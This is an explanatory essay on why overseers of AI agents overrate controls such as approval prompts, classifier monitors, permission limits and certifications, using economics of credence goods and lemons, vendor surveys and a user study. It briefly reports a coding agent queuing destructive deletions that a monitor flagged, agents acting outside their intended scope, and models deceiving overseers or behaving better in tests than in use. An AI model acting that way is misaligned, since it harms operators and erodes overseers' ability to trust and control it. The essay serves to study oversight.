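# Why overseers of AI agents overrate controls whose protection they cannot observe

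## What does it mean to overrate a control on an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or changing records, rather than only answering questions. These actions can delete data or leak secrets, so companies that use agents put controls on them. A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an agent. An overseer is anyone answerable for what a deployed agent does, from the programmer who approves a single command to the executive who approves the whole deployment.

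Overseers can fairly easily find out which controls exist, but it is much harder for them to find out how much harm those controls prevent. They can be wrong about this for years because nothing happens to correct them. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, first in markets such as used cars and car repairs and later in computer security, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI agents.

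A software company's programmers might use a coding agent, which reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. One such agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, whose documentation describes its controls. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous. A control that watches an agent in this way is called a monitor. Administrators can add deny rules, which block chosen actions in every mode, and a sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach while it runs. The company might also want a certificate from its vendor. Cursor, which sells a rival coding agent, went to the audit firm Schellman for an examination against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. For coding agents, the standard's requirements include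 protecting secrets and cover an agent's permissions.

The executive who approved all this can see plenty of data on how the agent is used. Anthropic lets administrators export eight counts, including sessions, lines of code, commits, cost, and the file edits that users accepted or rejected. A separate log records whether a user, a setting or an automatic script allowed each tool use. None of the eight counts measures harm prevented, and it is hard to see how one could, since harm that a control prevents does not occur and leaves nothing to log.

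### Presence, activity and protection

A control is present once someone has installed it and switched it on. It is active when it does something, such as asking a question or blocking a command. It protects only if expected harm (each possible loss weighted by its probability) is lower than it would be in the same deployment without the control. Protection is that reduction in expected harm.

*The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008), an essay on the economics of security, illustrates the gap with a burglar alarm. The owner can set the alarm, hear it beep and conclude that it works as the manual describes, but this doesn't show whether the house will now have fewer or less costly burglaries. Anyone can test a gate by kicking it, but the alarm's owner lacks a burglar's knowledge and so cannot learn much by pretending to be one. A hired burglar might be incompetent, untypical or dishonest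 about the result.

Each control in the coding deployment has its own version of the beep:

| Control | Evidence that it is present | Evidence that it is active | What protection would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Manual mode is on | Users accept and reject actions | Users refuse the harmful actions |
| Monitor | The classifier is on | It blocks some actions | The blocked actions would have done harm, and few harmful ones pass |
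| Permission limits | Deny rules stand in the settings | The agent runs into them | The barred actions include the costly ones |
| Vendor's certificate | The vendor displays a badge | An auditor repeats the tests | The agent does less harm in the buyer's own systems because of the audit |

People, including those who know the product well, easily infer the last column from the middle ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll firm, included an action that the classifier denied, and offers this as "evidence it's doing real work". A denial shows that the classifier acted, but it may have stopped either a disaster or a harmless command. According to Anthropic's own documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems.

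Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 sessions contain an action that would do serious harm. Two monitors each block something in 100 sessions, but one catches 18 of the 20 harmful actions and the other catches only 2. The executive's screen shows a denial rate of 10% for both.

The same announcement contains better evidence. Anthropic describes an internal session in which its agent queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and the monitor flagged the commands. The harm that would have followed is fairly clear, so the case is evidence that the monitor provided protection, not just that it was active. But a single case can't show how often the monitor catches or misses such commands.

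Approval prompts have been overrated in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, states that asking users before running commands "keeps users safe", then adds that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention. If attention fades, the prompts still appear but protect users less and less. When the company later showed paid testers a dangerous command, most of them approved it. A control can even push people towards something worse. By Anthropic's account, Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were bypassing permission checks altogether. A fair estimate of how much the prompts protected users would have to subtract the risk added by those bypasses.

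### Who buys and who sells assurance

Much of what is sold around controls is assurance, meaning grounds for believing that an agent is safe enough, and much of it passes through several organizations. Developers sell agents with built-in controls and publish test results about them. Other vendors sell safeguards to add on top. Certifiers sell a judgement on the result. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page from the British standards body, promises "credible, independent evidence to support confidence" in agents. The agent's vendor is usually the one who buys that evidence, then uses it to sell the agent. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from a seller of customer-service agents, a certified company also receives a badge for its website footer or sales material.

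Lovable is a platform for building software with AI. In the company's announcement, *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, Gustafsson (2026) tells customers and their security teams that the certificate means "proof, not just promises". The claim has some substance, since an accredited auditor reviewed Lovable against 51 requirements and the company faces new tests every quarter. But the rest of the sentence makes clear that the proof is of Lovable meeting an external bar for agent security. It doesn't establish how much less harm a customer will suffer as a result, which depends partly on which data and systems the customer connects.

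Inside the deploying company, the security team accepts the vendor's evidence and recommends the product to an executive, who presents it to the board. *What is AIUC-1*, a page by the consultancy CompliancePoint, recommends certification to organisations that want to demonstrate security to customers, "internal executives, or board members". The company may then show the same documents to its own customers, who bear some of the harm if the agent goes wrong, and to a regulator, who doesn't pay for the assurance but decides whether to accept it.

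Grigg asks whether a manager who proposes a big supplier's product to the board is "buying or selling". She is doing both. As a buyer, she has reason to doubt the vendor's claims. Once she has chosen the product, the board is her customer, and her standing depends on the product looking like a good choice. Grigg uses the example to argue that the usual economic picture of a knowing seller and an ignorant buyer fits security poorly, because sellers, too, often do not know how well their products protect.

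An overseer's distance from the agent also matters. A programmer who answers prompts at least sees the commands, while the executive sees totals and the board may see one slide with a badge on it. Evidence that a control exists reaches every level intact, because a badge looks the same to everyone, but the details that would help someone judge how well it protects tend to stay with the people who handle the agent.

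### Why protection is mostly a credence good

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the classes with everyday examples. Buyers already know the characteristics of ordinary goods, such as petrol. They can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before they pay. They learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by using them. The economist Phillip Nelson proposed this scheme in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

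The term is now used in two ways. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) applies it where an expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A driver whose car has broken down cannot tell whether it needs an adjustment or a new engine. The driver will find out if the mechanic does too little, because the car still will not run, but may never find out if the mechanic does too much. Other economists, as Dulleck and colleagues explain, use the term for qualities that are "expensive to judge even after purchase", such as whether a fishing fleet caught its tuna without harming dolphins. In this case the buyer knows what she wants but cannot tell from eating the tuna whether she got it.

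An overseer of an AI agent knows that she wants less harm, but she doesn't know whether a control delivers it. A driver can at least check whether a repaired car runs. The overseer has no such test, because an agent with a weak monitor runs just as well as an agent with a good one and, on most days, does no more damage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with a piece of folk advice, which is to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk of the car. This stops the mechanic from charging for a part he never changed, but it helps show whether the car needed the part only if the customer can inspect the old one and understand what was wrong with it. An agent's activity log has the same limitation, since few executives have the expertise to interpret it.

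The word "mostly" is needed because a single product has different kinds of qualities. An administrator can test a deny rule before relying on it. How often a monitor interrupts work is an experience quality, which users learn within days. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and a buyer could check its own records for a similar gain. Buyers therefore learn how convenient a control is by using it, while how well it protects them stays unclear, which gives them a reason to choose on convenience.

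Judging a control can be expensive without being impossible. Grigg's pessimism about testing rests partly on the burglar, who looks for whatever gaps the test missed. Some threats to agents are like that, but others are plain mistakes, as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong directory. An agent making such a mistake isn't trying to defeat the monitor, so an overseer can stage the mistake more faithfully than a homeowner can stage a burglary, though staging it still costs money.

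### What a control is worth

Grigg gives a formula for the benefit of a security product. Let an event cost C on average and occur with probability p, so that the expected loss is Cp. A control cuts the loss from each event by a fraction S and cuts the probability of the event by a fraction s. The expected loss that remains is C(1 − S) × p(1 − s), and the benefit b is the difference:

b = Cp − C(1 − S)p(1 − s) = Cp(S + s − sS)

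The last term, sS, prevents double counting, because an incident that never happens cannot also become cheaper.

To overrate a control is to believe that it protects more than it does. Suppose the software company fears that its agent will destroy a production database. The loss would be $1 million and its probability in a given year is 0.05, so the expected annual loss is $50,000. Backups would halve the damage (S = 0.5), and a monitor reduces the probability by a fraction s. If s = 0.8, backups and monitor together are worth $50,000 × (0.5 + 0.8 − 0.4) = $45,000 a year. If s = 0.1, they are worth $50,000 × (0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05) = $27,500. The company overrates the monitor if it believes that s is 0.8 when it is actually 0.1, and it then overestimates the value of the two controls by $17,500 a year.

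The mistake about the monitor is larger than the total suggests. Backups alone would bring $25,000, so the overseer believes the monitor adds $20,000 when it actually adds $2,500. She has overrated the package by about two thirds and the monitor eightfold. A strong control can make a weak one look better than it is whenever an overseer judges a set of safeguards as a whole.

Overrating a control can lead to a bad purchase. At $35,000 a year, the package seems to gain the company $10,000 but actually loses it $7,500. The larger danger is probably that the overseer will give the agent access to more valuable systems because she believes the remaining expected loss is $5,000, when it is $22,500. If the possible loss rises to $3 million and nothing else changes, she will estimate the remaining expected loss at $15,000. It will actually be $67,500, which is more than the $50,000 the company faced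 before it had any controls.

She would be very slow to discover her mistake from experience. The chance of a year without an incident is 95.5% with the monitor she actually has, compared with 99% with the one she thinks she has. Even with the weaker monitor, the chance of ten years in a row without an incident is about 63%, and hardly any company will run the same agent behind the same monitor for that long.

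## Do overseers of AI agents overrate their controls?

To find out whether overseers overrate a control, a researcher has to compare how well they think it protects with how well it does. In 2026, security companies paid for several surveys of overseers, and in the best known of them between 80% and 95% of respondents said they were confident. The companies compared this confidence with things that are easier to ask about, such as how respondents set permissions or whether they had suffered an incident, but none of the surveys measured protection. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely those answers track protection.

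### Confidence and permissions

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. All worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying agents or considering it. According to TechInformed, 71% worked for organisations based in North America.

EMA asked these leaders how confident they were that their agents had no more access than necessary. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were very confident (48.5%) or somewhat confident (45.5%). But only 32.7% said their agents received least-privilege access, meaning only the permissions a task requires. Another 38.1% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically, while 7.9% gave broad access that they rarely or never reviewed. Nearly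 11% gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

The published totals give only a minimum for how many leaders were confident and also had loosely limited agents. Since 94% were confident and 67.3% did not use least privilege, at least 61.3% were in both groups (94 + 67.3 − 100). So most of the leaders trusted a limit that, by their own description, was probably looser than the work required. But the minimum share who were very confident and did not use least privilege is only 15.8%, and many of the other confident leaders may have been only mildly hopeful.

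The question about permissions also concerned new agents, as TechInformed notes. The question about confidence covered all agents, and a periodic review might already have removed some of their excess permissions. Cequence Security's press release, *New Cequence & EMA Research*, makes the gap look a little worse than it was. It says the remaining two-thirds all had broad standing permissions, but SecureWorld's breakdown puts only 46% in that category.

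EMA's survey is still the best of the survey evidence, because both answers are about the same control. Randolph Barr, Cequence's chief information security officer, told SecureWorld that such confidence is "usually measuring compliance, not cyber." He said staff agree to a policy, and the company assumes that following it makes agents secure. His explanation is plausible, though his employer sells the alternative to relying on policy. EMA did not measure how much harm the limits prevent, and even loose limits prevent some.

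### Confidence and incidents

AvePoint, which sells data security and software for managing agents, compared confidence with incidents instead. For its report *The State of AI 2026* (2026), Osterman Research surveyed 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. According to an AvePoint press release (2026), 82.7% were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had experienced an AI-related incident of unauthorised access in the previous 12 months.

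AvePoint calls this a paradox and suggests that confidence may be "functioning as a risk indicator rather than a protective factor", but its most confident group had fewer incidents than the next most confident. With about 241 and 379 people in the two groups, a ten-point difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Perhaps the extremely confident had better controls, or perhaps an incident had lowered the confidence of the others.

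To know whether confidence is a bad sign, we would need the incident rate among the remaining 17% or so of people, who were neither very nor extremely confident. AvePoint doesn't publish that rate, or an overall rate for this kind of incident. Confidence would be a fairly useful sign of safety if 90% of the less confident group had an incident, but a warning sign if only 40% did.

The answers also cover different periods, because respondents rated their current ability to prevent unauthorised access but reported incidents from the past year. In the same survey, 95.5% said they had taken at least one step to deal with security concerns about agents, and 54.8% had added human checks. A company that leaked data in the autumn and fixed the cause by spring could have good reason to be confident in June.

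It is also unclear how serious these incidents were. AvePoint's best-known figure, that 88.4% of organisations had a security breach due to agents, includes cases where poor logging hampered an investigation. For generative AI, the most common "breach" was an assistant producing inaccurate, untrustworthy or altered content, which 40.1% reported. Only 4.1% reported that an unauthorised party had got into their generative AI tools. AvePoint published these breakdowns in an article that also recommends AgentPulse, its own product for finding and monitoring agents.

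Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) has similar weaknesses. Okta sells access-management software and commissioned the firm Apprize360 to survey 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. Of the executives, 90% were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used, and 95% were confident that it could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. Only 34% said their organisation always applied the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to people.

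Okta treats the 34% as a reason to doubt the 95%, but a company that wants tighter limits on an agent than on an employee would also have to say that it treats them differently. Okta also contrasts the executives' 90% with the 52% of workers who had used AI tools without approval. In describing its method, Okta doesn't indicate that the executives and workers came from the same companies, so the executives may have been right about their own companies.

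Both EMA and Okta count close calls as bad outcomes. In EMA's survey, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. This includes 29% who suffered a measurable impact and 36% who caught the action before it did material damage, which is what controls are for. Companies can also report only the incidents they notice, so a company that replaces a poor monitor with a good one may report more incidents the following year, and a company with a very poor monitor could truthfully report none.

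### How the wording changes the answer

Survey respondents can report much less visibility into AI systems when asked a narrower question. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

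Other surveys have asked narrow or demanding questions, and respondents gave less confident answers. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* covers a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by Rubrik, a data-security company. CIO Influence's *Proofpoint Research Reveals Half of Global Organizations Experienced AI Incidents* (2026) reports results from Proofpoint, another security vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked about switching agents off permanently. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports on a Cisco survey of 2,050 engineers and IT operations staff, which included questions about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact.

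| What respondents judged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Can we detect AI acting outside its scope? | 95% confident | Okta |
| Do our agents have no more access than they need? | 94% at least somewhat confident | SecureWorld, on EMA |
| Can we see how AI accesses data and systems? | 84% yes | Zorz |
| Can we prevent unauthorised access to data? | 82.7% very or extremely confident | AvePoint |
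| Can we monitor effectively for hallucinations? | 58% yes | Palmer, on Cisco |
| Can we see and audit every action an agent takes? | 49% yes | Zorz |
| Would our controls detect compromised AI? | Under half fully confident | CIO Influence, on Proofpoint |
| Do we have full visibility into our agents? | 23% yes | Security MEA, on Rubrik |
| Do we fully retire our agents? | 19% highly confident | Cloud Security Alliance |

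The samples and answer scales differ, so the exact order of the rows means little. Questions that use words such as "every" and "fully" are also harder to answer yes to. But the figures vary so widely that the highest ones are hard to take as settled beliefs about protection. An overseer who calls herself confident but says she can't audit every action may have a fairly accurate picture of her controls and a loose idea of what "confident" means.

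The largest of these surveys fits least well with the idea that overseers widely overrate their controls. Vanson Bourne, a research firm, surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control its use of AI. The article names no sponsor, though it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy.

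People can overrate their controls even when they say those controls need work, though saying so suggests that they don't. An overseer who thinks her monitor catches 70% of harmful actions, and wishes it caught 90%, is overrating it badly if it catches 30%. Some of those who said their controls need work may also have been complaining about delay. In the same survey, 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and nine in ten of those also wanted more effective approval and control.

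### The same ratings whatever the incidents

In late 2009, long before AI agents, Forrester Consulting surveyed 305 organisations in the United States, Europe, Australia and New Zealand about their security controls. Each had more than 5,000 employees. Microsoft and the security company RSA paid for the survey. Respondents reported their incidents over two years and graded each control they had fully rolled out, from 0 for "shelfware" (an unused product) to 3 for "very effective".

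Forrester's *The Value Of Corporate Secrets* (2010) compares the quarter of firms with the most valuable information to the quarter with the least valuable. The first group averaged 59.5 incidents and the second 14.4, yet they graded their controls almost identically, at 2.5 and 2.6. Forrester commented that "one of them must be wrong".

That doesn't follow, because an incident count includes only the incidents that controls failed to stop. Suppose both groups had controls that stopped three-quarters of incidents. Firms that would have had 238 incidents without controls would report 59.5, and firms that would have had about 58 would report 14.4. The firms with valuable information did have more to protect. Their information was worth about 20 times as much, and they dealt with an average of 168 outside parties, compared with 104 for the other firms.

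Many of the incidents were also ones that some good controls don't prevent. Of the roughly 40 that an average firm reported, 11 were lost smartphones and 7 were lost laptops. Encrypting a laptop can make its loss nearly harmless but doesn't prevent the loss, so encryption could work perfectly without changing the number of incidents.

Forrester gives less space to a better comparison. When it sorted firms by their number of incidents, or by their spending on security, the top and bottom quarters still graded their controls between 2.5 and 2.6. Differences in exposure could explain part of this, but it seems much more likely that the grades had little to do with results than that controls were equally good however the firms were divided.

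Grades like these are uninformative, but not necessarily too high. If every firm gives itself 2.5 and the quality of controls varies, some firms overrate their controls and others underrate them. Forrester had no independent measure of the controls' effectiveness, so it could not show which error was more common.

Grigg, whose essay on silver bullets supplied the formula for a control's benefit, discussed the survey within weeks on his blog, Financial Cryptography, in *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010). He accepted that buyers of security were uninformed but pointed out that Microsoft and RSA were sellers, with little interest in measuring their own performance. He proposed asking buyers and suppliers similar questions, then checking whether the suppliers' claims were related to the incident rate.

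A recent survey by Veeam, which sells backup software, comes closer to testing confidence against results, although it concerns security in general. According to Channel Post MEA's *Veeam Reveals a Growing Gap Between Cyber Resilience Confidence and Actual Recovery* (2026), 90% of respondents were confident that they could recover from a cyber incident within their target times. Among organisations where ransomware (software that locks up data for a ransom) had affected data or operations, only 28% recovered all the affected data. Those victims may have had worse defences than most, and the confidence figure is about recovering on time rather than recovering everything. But a company that has tried to restore its files at least knows how well its backups worked, while few overseers of AI agents know this about their monitors.

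### A test with known faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) made up for the missing measure by choosing the faults themselves, so they knew what a careful reviewer should find. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several recalled that they didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

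In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The tasks came in two rounds of three, and each round included all three of the following conditions in varying order:

- **No defect:** the agent's code was correct and passed the automatic checks.
- **Silent defect:** the code was wrong but still passed the checks.
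- **Visible failure:** the code was wrong, the checks failed, and a comment pointed out the problem.

The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over. In one task, the agent had to add up customers' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen a balance equal to the charge instead of zero.

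In the first round, participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks. The researchers then showed them how their first three solutions had done, and in the second round they resolved it in 18 of 35. Across both rounds, participants failed to resolve it in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People were nearly as confident after missing a defect as after resolving one. Their confidence averaged 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for resolved ones in the first round, and 3.94 and 4.22 in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that the feedback had made confidence a better guide to whether people had resolved a defect. Feedback may have helped people find defects, although practice could also explain the improvement. They did extra checking about as often in both rounds but recognised the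 defect more often in the second.

In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did something beyond running the required checks. In 23, the extra effort was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant. A manager reading the session logs would have seen an active reviewer in more than nine in ten tasks, but the review removed the defect in about four in ten.

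Participants had some sense of how hard they had looked. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they resolved. But their confidence reflected little of this. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with agentic tools made no measurable difference.

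Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only very briefly. When a silent defect came straight after one, they resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). This would be worrying if it held up, because reviewers would repeatedly lose attention when working with an agent that is usually right. The researchers call the result suggestive, and the 11 tasks came from only six people. Across the whole sample, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects before they had met a visible failure (38.9%) as afterwards (40%).

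It is also unclear whether high confidence was a mistake. A third of the tasks had no defect, and another third had a defect that the checks flagged. If participants fixed nearly all the visible failures, about 80% of their final solutions were right, and someone who answered 4 out of 5 every time may not have been far off on average. But participants couldn't tell the bad solutions from the good ones. The researchers also didn't ask them what share of silent defects they expected to catch, which would have been the most direct test of whether they overrated their own review.

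The 61% miss rate is specific to these six defects. Participants resolved the easiest in 9 of 12 tasks and the hardest in only 1 of 12, while their average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on all six. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. People might check more carefully at work, or less carefully because faults would be rarer than in this experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues cite older research in which people monitored reliable machines less closely.

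### How strong is the case?

The evidence that individuals overrate their own reviews is fairly strong. People who review an agent's work can miss most of the hidden faults and feel almost as sure as when they find them. This finding comes from a single small programming experiment, but the researchers knew the right answers, unlike those who ran the surveys. Anthropic's test of manual approval, in which most paid testers approved a dangerous command, is consistent with it. It is still unknown how far people overrate their reviews in ordinary work, where serious faults are rarer and the stakes are higher.

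The case that organisations overrate their controls is weaker. EMA's survey is good evidence that many leaders think their permission limits are tighter than they are, and Forrester's suggests that companies grade their controls without much regard to results. But AvePoint's and Okta's figures would look much the same if most of the confident respondents had sound controls and still had a few incidents. A large majority in the Vanson Bourne survey said their controls needed work. Organisations probably overrate controls that depend on human review, since executives rely on reports from reviewers who don't know what they have missed. But that is an inference from the experiment, and none of these surveys compared a company's rating of a monitor with the share of harmful actions the monitor caught.

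## What happens to a market when buyers cannot see how well a safeguard protects?

In a 1970 paper on used cars, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can lose its good products when sellers know the quality of what they are selling and buyers don't. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad car. Security researchers took up the idea in the 2000s, and by 2026 several papers had applied it to AI agents. It explains rather well why a good safeguard might fail to sell, but it doesn't explain why anyone would trust a poor one.

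### Akerlof's used cars

Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, illustrate the argument with a town where 100 used cars are for sale. Fifty are in good condition and worth $2,000 each, and 50 are lemons worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers know only the proportions.

A buyer who picks at random is equally likely to get a good car or a lemon, so a car is worth $1,500 to her on average, and she won't offer more. But the owners of good cars, which are worth $2,000, won't sell them for $1,500. Buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to about $1,000. Fifty good cars go unsold, although some buyers would have paid $2,000 for a car they knew was good.

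If a share q of the cars on offer is good, buyers will pay 1,000 + 1,000q dollars. That reaches $2,000 only when every car is good, so even one lemon drives out the good cars.

Real markets are usually less fragile, because a car is often worth more to the buyer than to the seller. If the owners of good cars are moving abroad and would accept $1,400, the buyers' offer of $1,500 is enough, and all 100 cars sell. The market then fails only if fewer than 40% of the cars are good, because buyers would offer less than $1,400. Hidden quality does the most damage when poor goods are common or good ones are expensive to supply.

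### From cars to security products

Anderson brought the argument to computer security in 2001 with *Why Information Security is Hard*, in which he asked why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even in fairly competitive markets. In his version, 100 cars are worth $3,000 and 100 are worth $1,000, and the price starts at $2,000 but drops to $1,000. He added that the people who evaluate a product are often not the people who suffer when it fails. Managers often buy a big supplier's product they know is second-rate, because doing so makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

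*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) applied the idea to a USB stick called Secustick. Its maker claimed that it erased itself after too many wrong passwords and that the French intelligence service had approved it. Tweakers.net found that it neither erased nor encrypted anything. Schneier, a security expert, admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick was any better, because the makers all named the same encryption methods and made the same claims. A secure stick takes longer to design and test, so an insecure one reaches the shops sooner, costs less and has more features.

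Akerlof's buyers know they can't judge quality and cut their offers accordingly, but Schneier's compare whatever they can measure, such as a firewall's speed, and "happily accept shallow data". More than 100 firewalls competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and by Schneier's account the few that succeeded were the ones that were easy to set up and didn't annoy people. An overseer who picks the monitor that interrupts her programmers least is making the same kind of choice.

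Schneier's evidence is one bad product and his own memory of several markets. A reader, John Neystadt, also objected that a used-car seller makes one sale and needn't care about his reputation, while a software company hopes to sell the next version too. This is a good objection for faults that customers notice. If a monitor keeps blocking harmless commands, its users will tell others. But its maker may keep a good reputation for years even if the monitor misses most harmful commands.

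### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Economists distinguish two problems that can arise when one side of a deal knows more than the other. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies both to AI. Adverse selection involves hidden information before the deal, as when a vendor sells a monitor it knows to be weak. Moral hazard involves hidden action after the deal, as when a vendor sells a good monitor and quietly stops maintaining it. A buyer can deal with adverse selection by sorting good sellers from bad ones before she pays, but to deal with moral hazard she has to make sure the seller loses out by slacking off later.

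Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard a miner works. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for the larger find provides one, and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

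The bonus works because the owner can see the gold. The buyer of a monitor sees only whether an incident occurred, which is a much poorer guide to effort. The software company that feared losing a production database had a 99% chance of a year without an incident with a good monitor and a 95.5% chance with a weak one. If it paid the vendor a bonus for each year without an incident, good work would raise the vendor's chance of earning the bonus by only 3.5 percentage points, so the bonus would have to be nearly 29 times the cost of that work to make it worthwhile. For the miner, whose chance rises by a third, three times the cost of the effort would be enough.

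Anderson and Moore suspect that moral hazard affected British banks. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually avoid a refund by telling customers that they were mistaken or lying. They spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, perhaps because staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. The two countries differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that banks can spend heavily on security and still be poorly protected.

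*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of competition. In its model, competing operators of AI agents choose which underlying AI model to use, how much effort to put into verification, and what to charge. They keep verifying because they would otherwise lose future business. This is plausible for errors that customers eventually discover, such as an invented citation in a report, but less so for a monitor's failures, since customers may never learn what it missed.

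### What if the seller doesn't know either?

Grigg rejected the comparison with lemons altogether. His blog, Financial Cryptography (2007), responded to Schneier on the day the article appeared, calling it "poor on the very economics it is trying to describe". He set out his own view in the essay on silver bullets. Everyone agreed that the owner of a burglar alarm can switch it on but can't test how well it protects the house. Grigg asked whether the alarm's maker knows any better, and sorted markets by who knows the quality of the goods:

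| | Buyer knows | Buyer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Efficient goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller doesn't know** | Limes (insurance) | Silver bullets (security) |

Grigg uses "limes" for the reverse of lemons, where the buyer knows more than the seller. For example, people who buy insurance may know how accident-prone they are, while the insurer doesn't. A silver bullet is a product that people promote as effective though they have no rational way to support the claim.

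Grigg argues that other writers wrongly inferred from buyers' ignorance that sellers were informed. An alarm maker has no special knowledge of what the next burglar will try, and burglars adapt to the standard tests. A carmaker has an easier job because nobody is trying to make its cars break down. Grigg also points to contracts in which sellers disclaim responsibility for whether a product suits its purpose, and quotes the security researcher Ravi Sandhu, who said his field was "completely clueless about what is good enough". Sellers can do well without understanding security if customers buy for other reasons.

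The point about attackers is the strongest of these. The disclaimers fit a market for lemons equally well, because a seller who knew its product was poor would write the same ones. Sandhu was discussing how much security a business needs, not how well a product works. Grigg describes his own observations as anecdotal. But Anderson and Moore accept part of his case, writing that security is sometimes "even worse than a lemons market" because the vendor doesn't know how secure its own software is. The remaining disagreement is about how often this happens.

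The seller's knowledge of the product matters because a warranty or a test might reveal what an informed seller knows. If the seller is ignorant too, someone first has to pay to find out how good the product is. Sellers can also sincerely believe in a useless product, so their honesty won't protect the buyer. The buyer may not learn from experience either. Grigg wrote on Financial Cryptography that someone who buys a lemon is "regrettably over-informed afterwards", while a company's head of security often isn't.

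Grigg expects buyers in this position to copy each other. Suppose three companies each use a different security product. If one is breached, the other two can blame it for not using the products they use. Each company can avoid this blame by buying all three products, and then none wants to be the first to drop one. The companies end up with the same "best practices", whether or not any of the products work.

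### Which kind of market is an AI safeguard in?

A vendor that has tested its agent monitor knows how many harmful actions the monitor caught in those tests. If the vendor hides a bad result, its customers are in a market for lemons, where sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't. But the monitor's detection rate may be different on a customer's systems, and neither side knows that rate when they sign the contract. For an agent's unintentional mistakes, the vendor could find out by testing more, though it may prefer not to if it expects a bad result. For deliberate attacks, the better comparison seems to be Grigg's market for silver bullets, where neither buyers nor sellers know how well a product protects.

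Safety training, in which a laboratory trains a model to avoid harmful behaviour, is further from a market for lemons. The laboratory knows how much work it did and its customers don't, so moral hazard is possible. But the laboratory may not know how the model will behave in situations that nobody tested. Rauba and colleagues note that even people who can read a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) find it hard to work out what the model is computing. They also cite evidence that some models deceive their overseers. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the laboratory has much the same problem as the alarm's maker.

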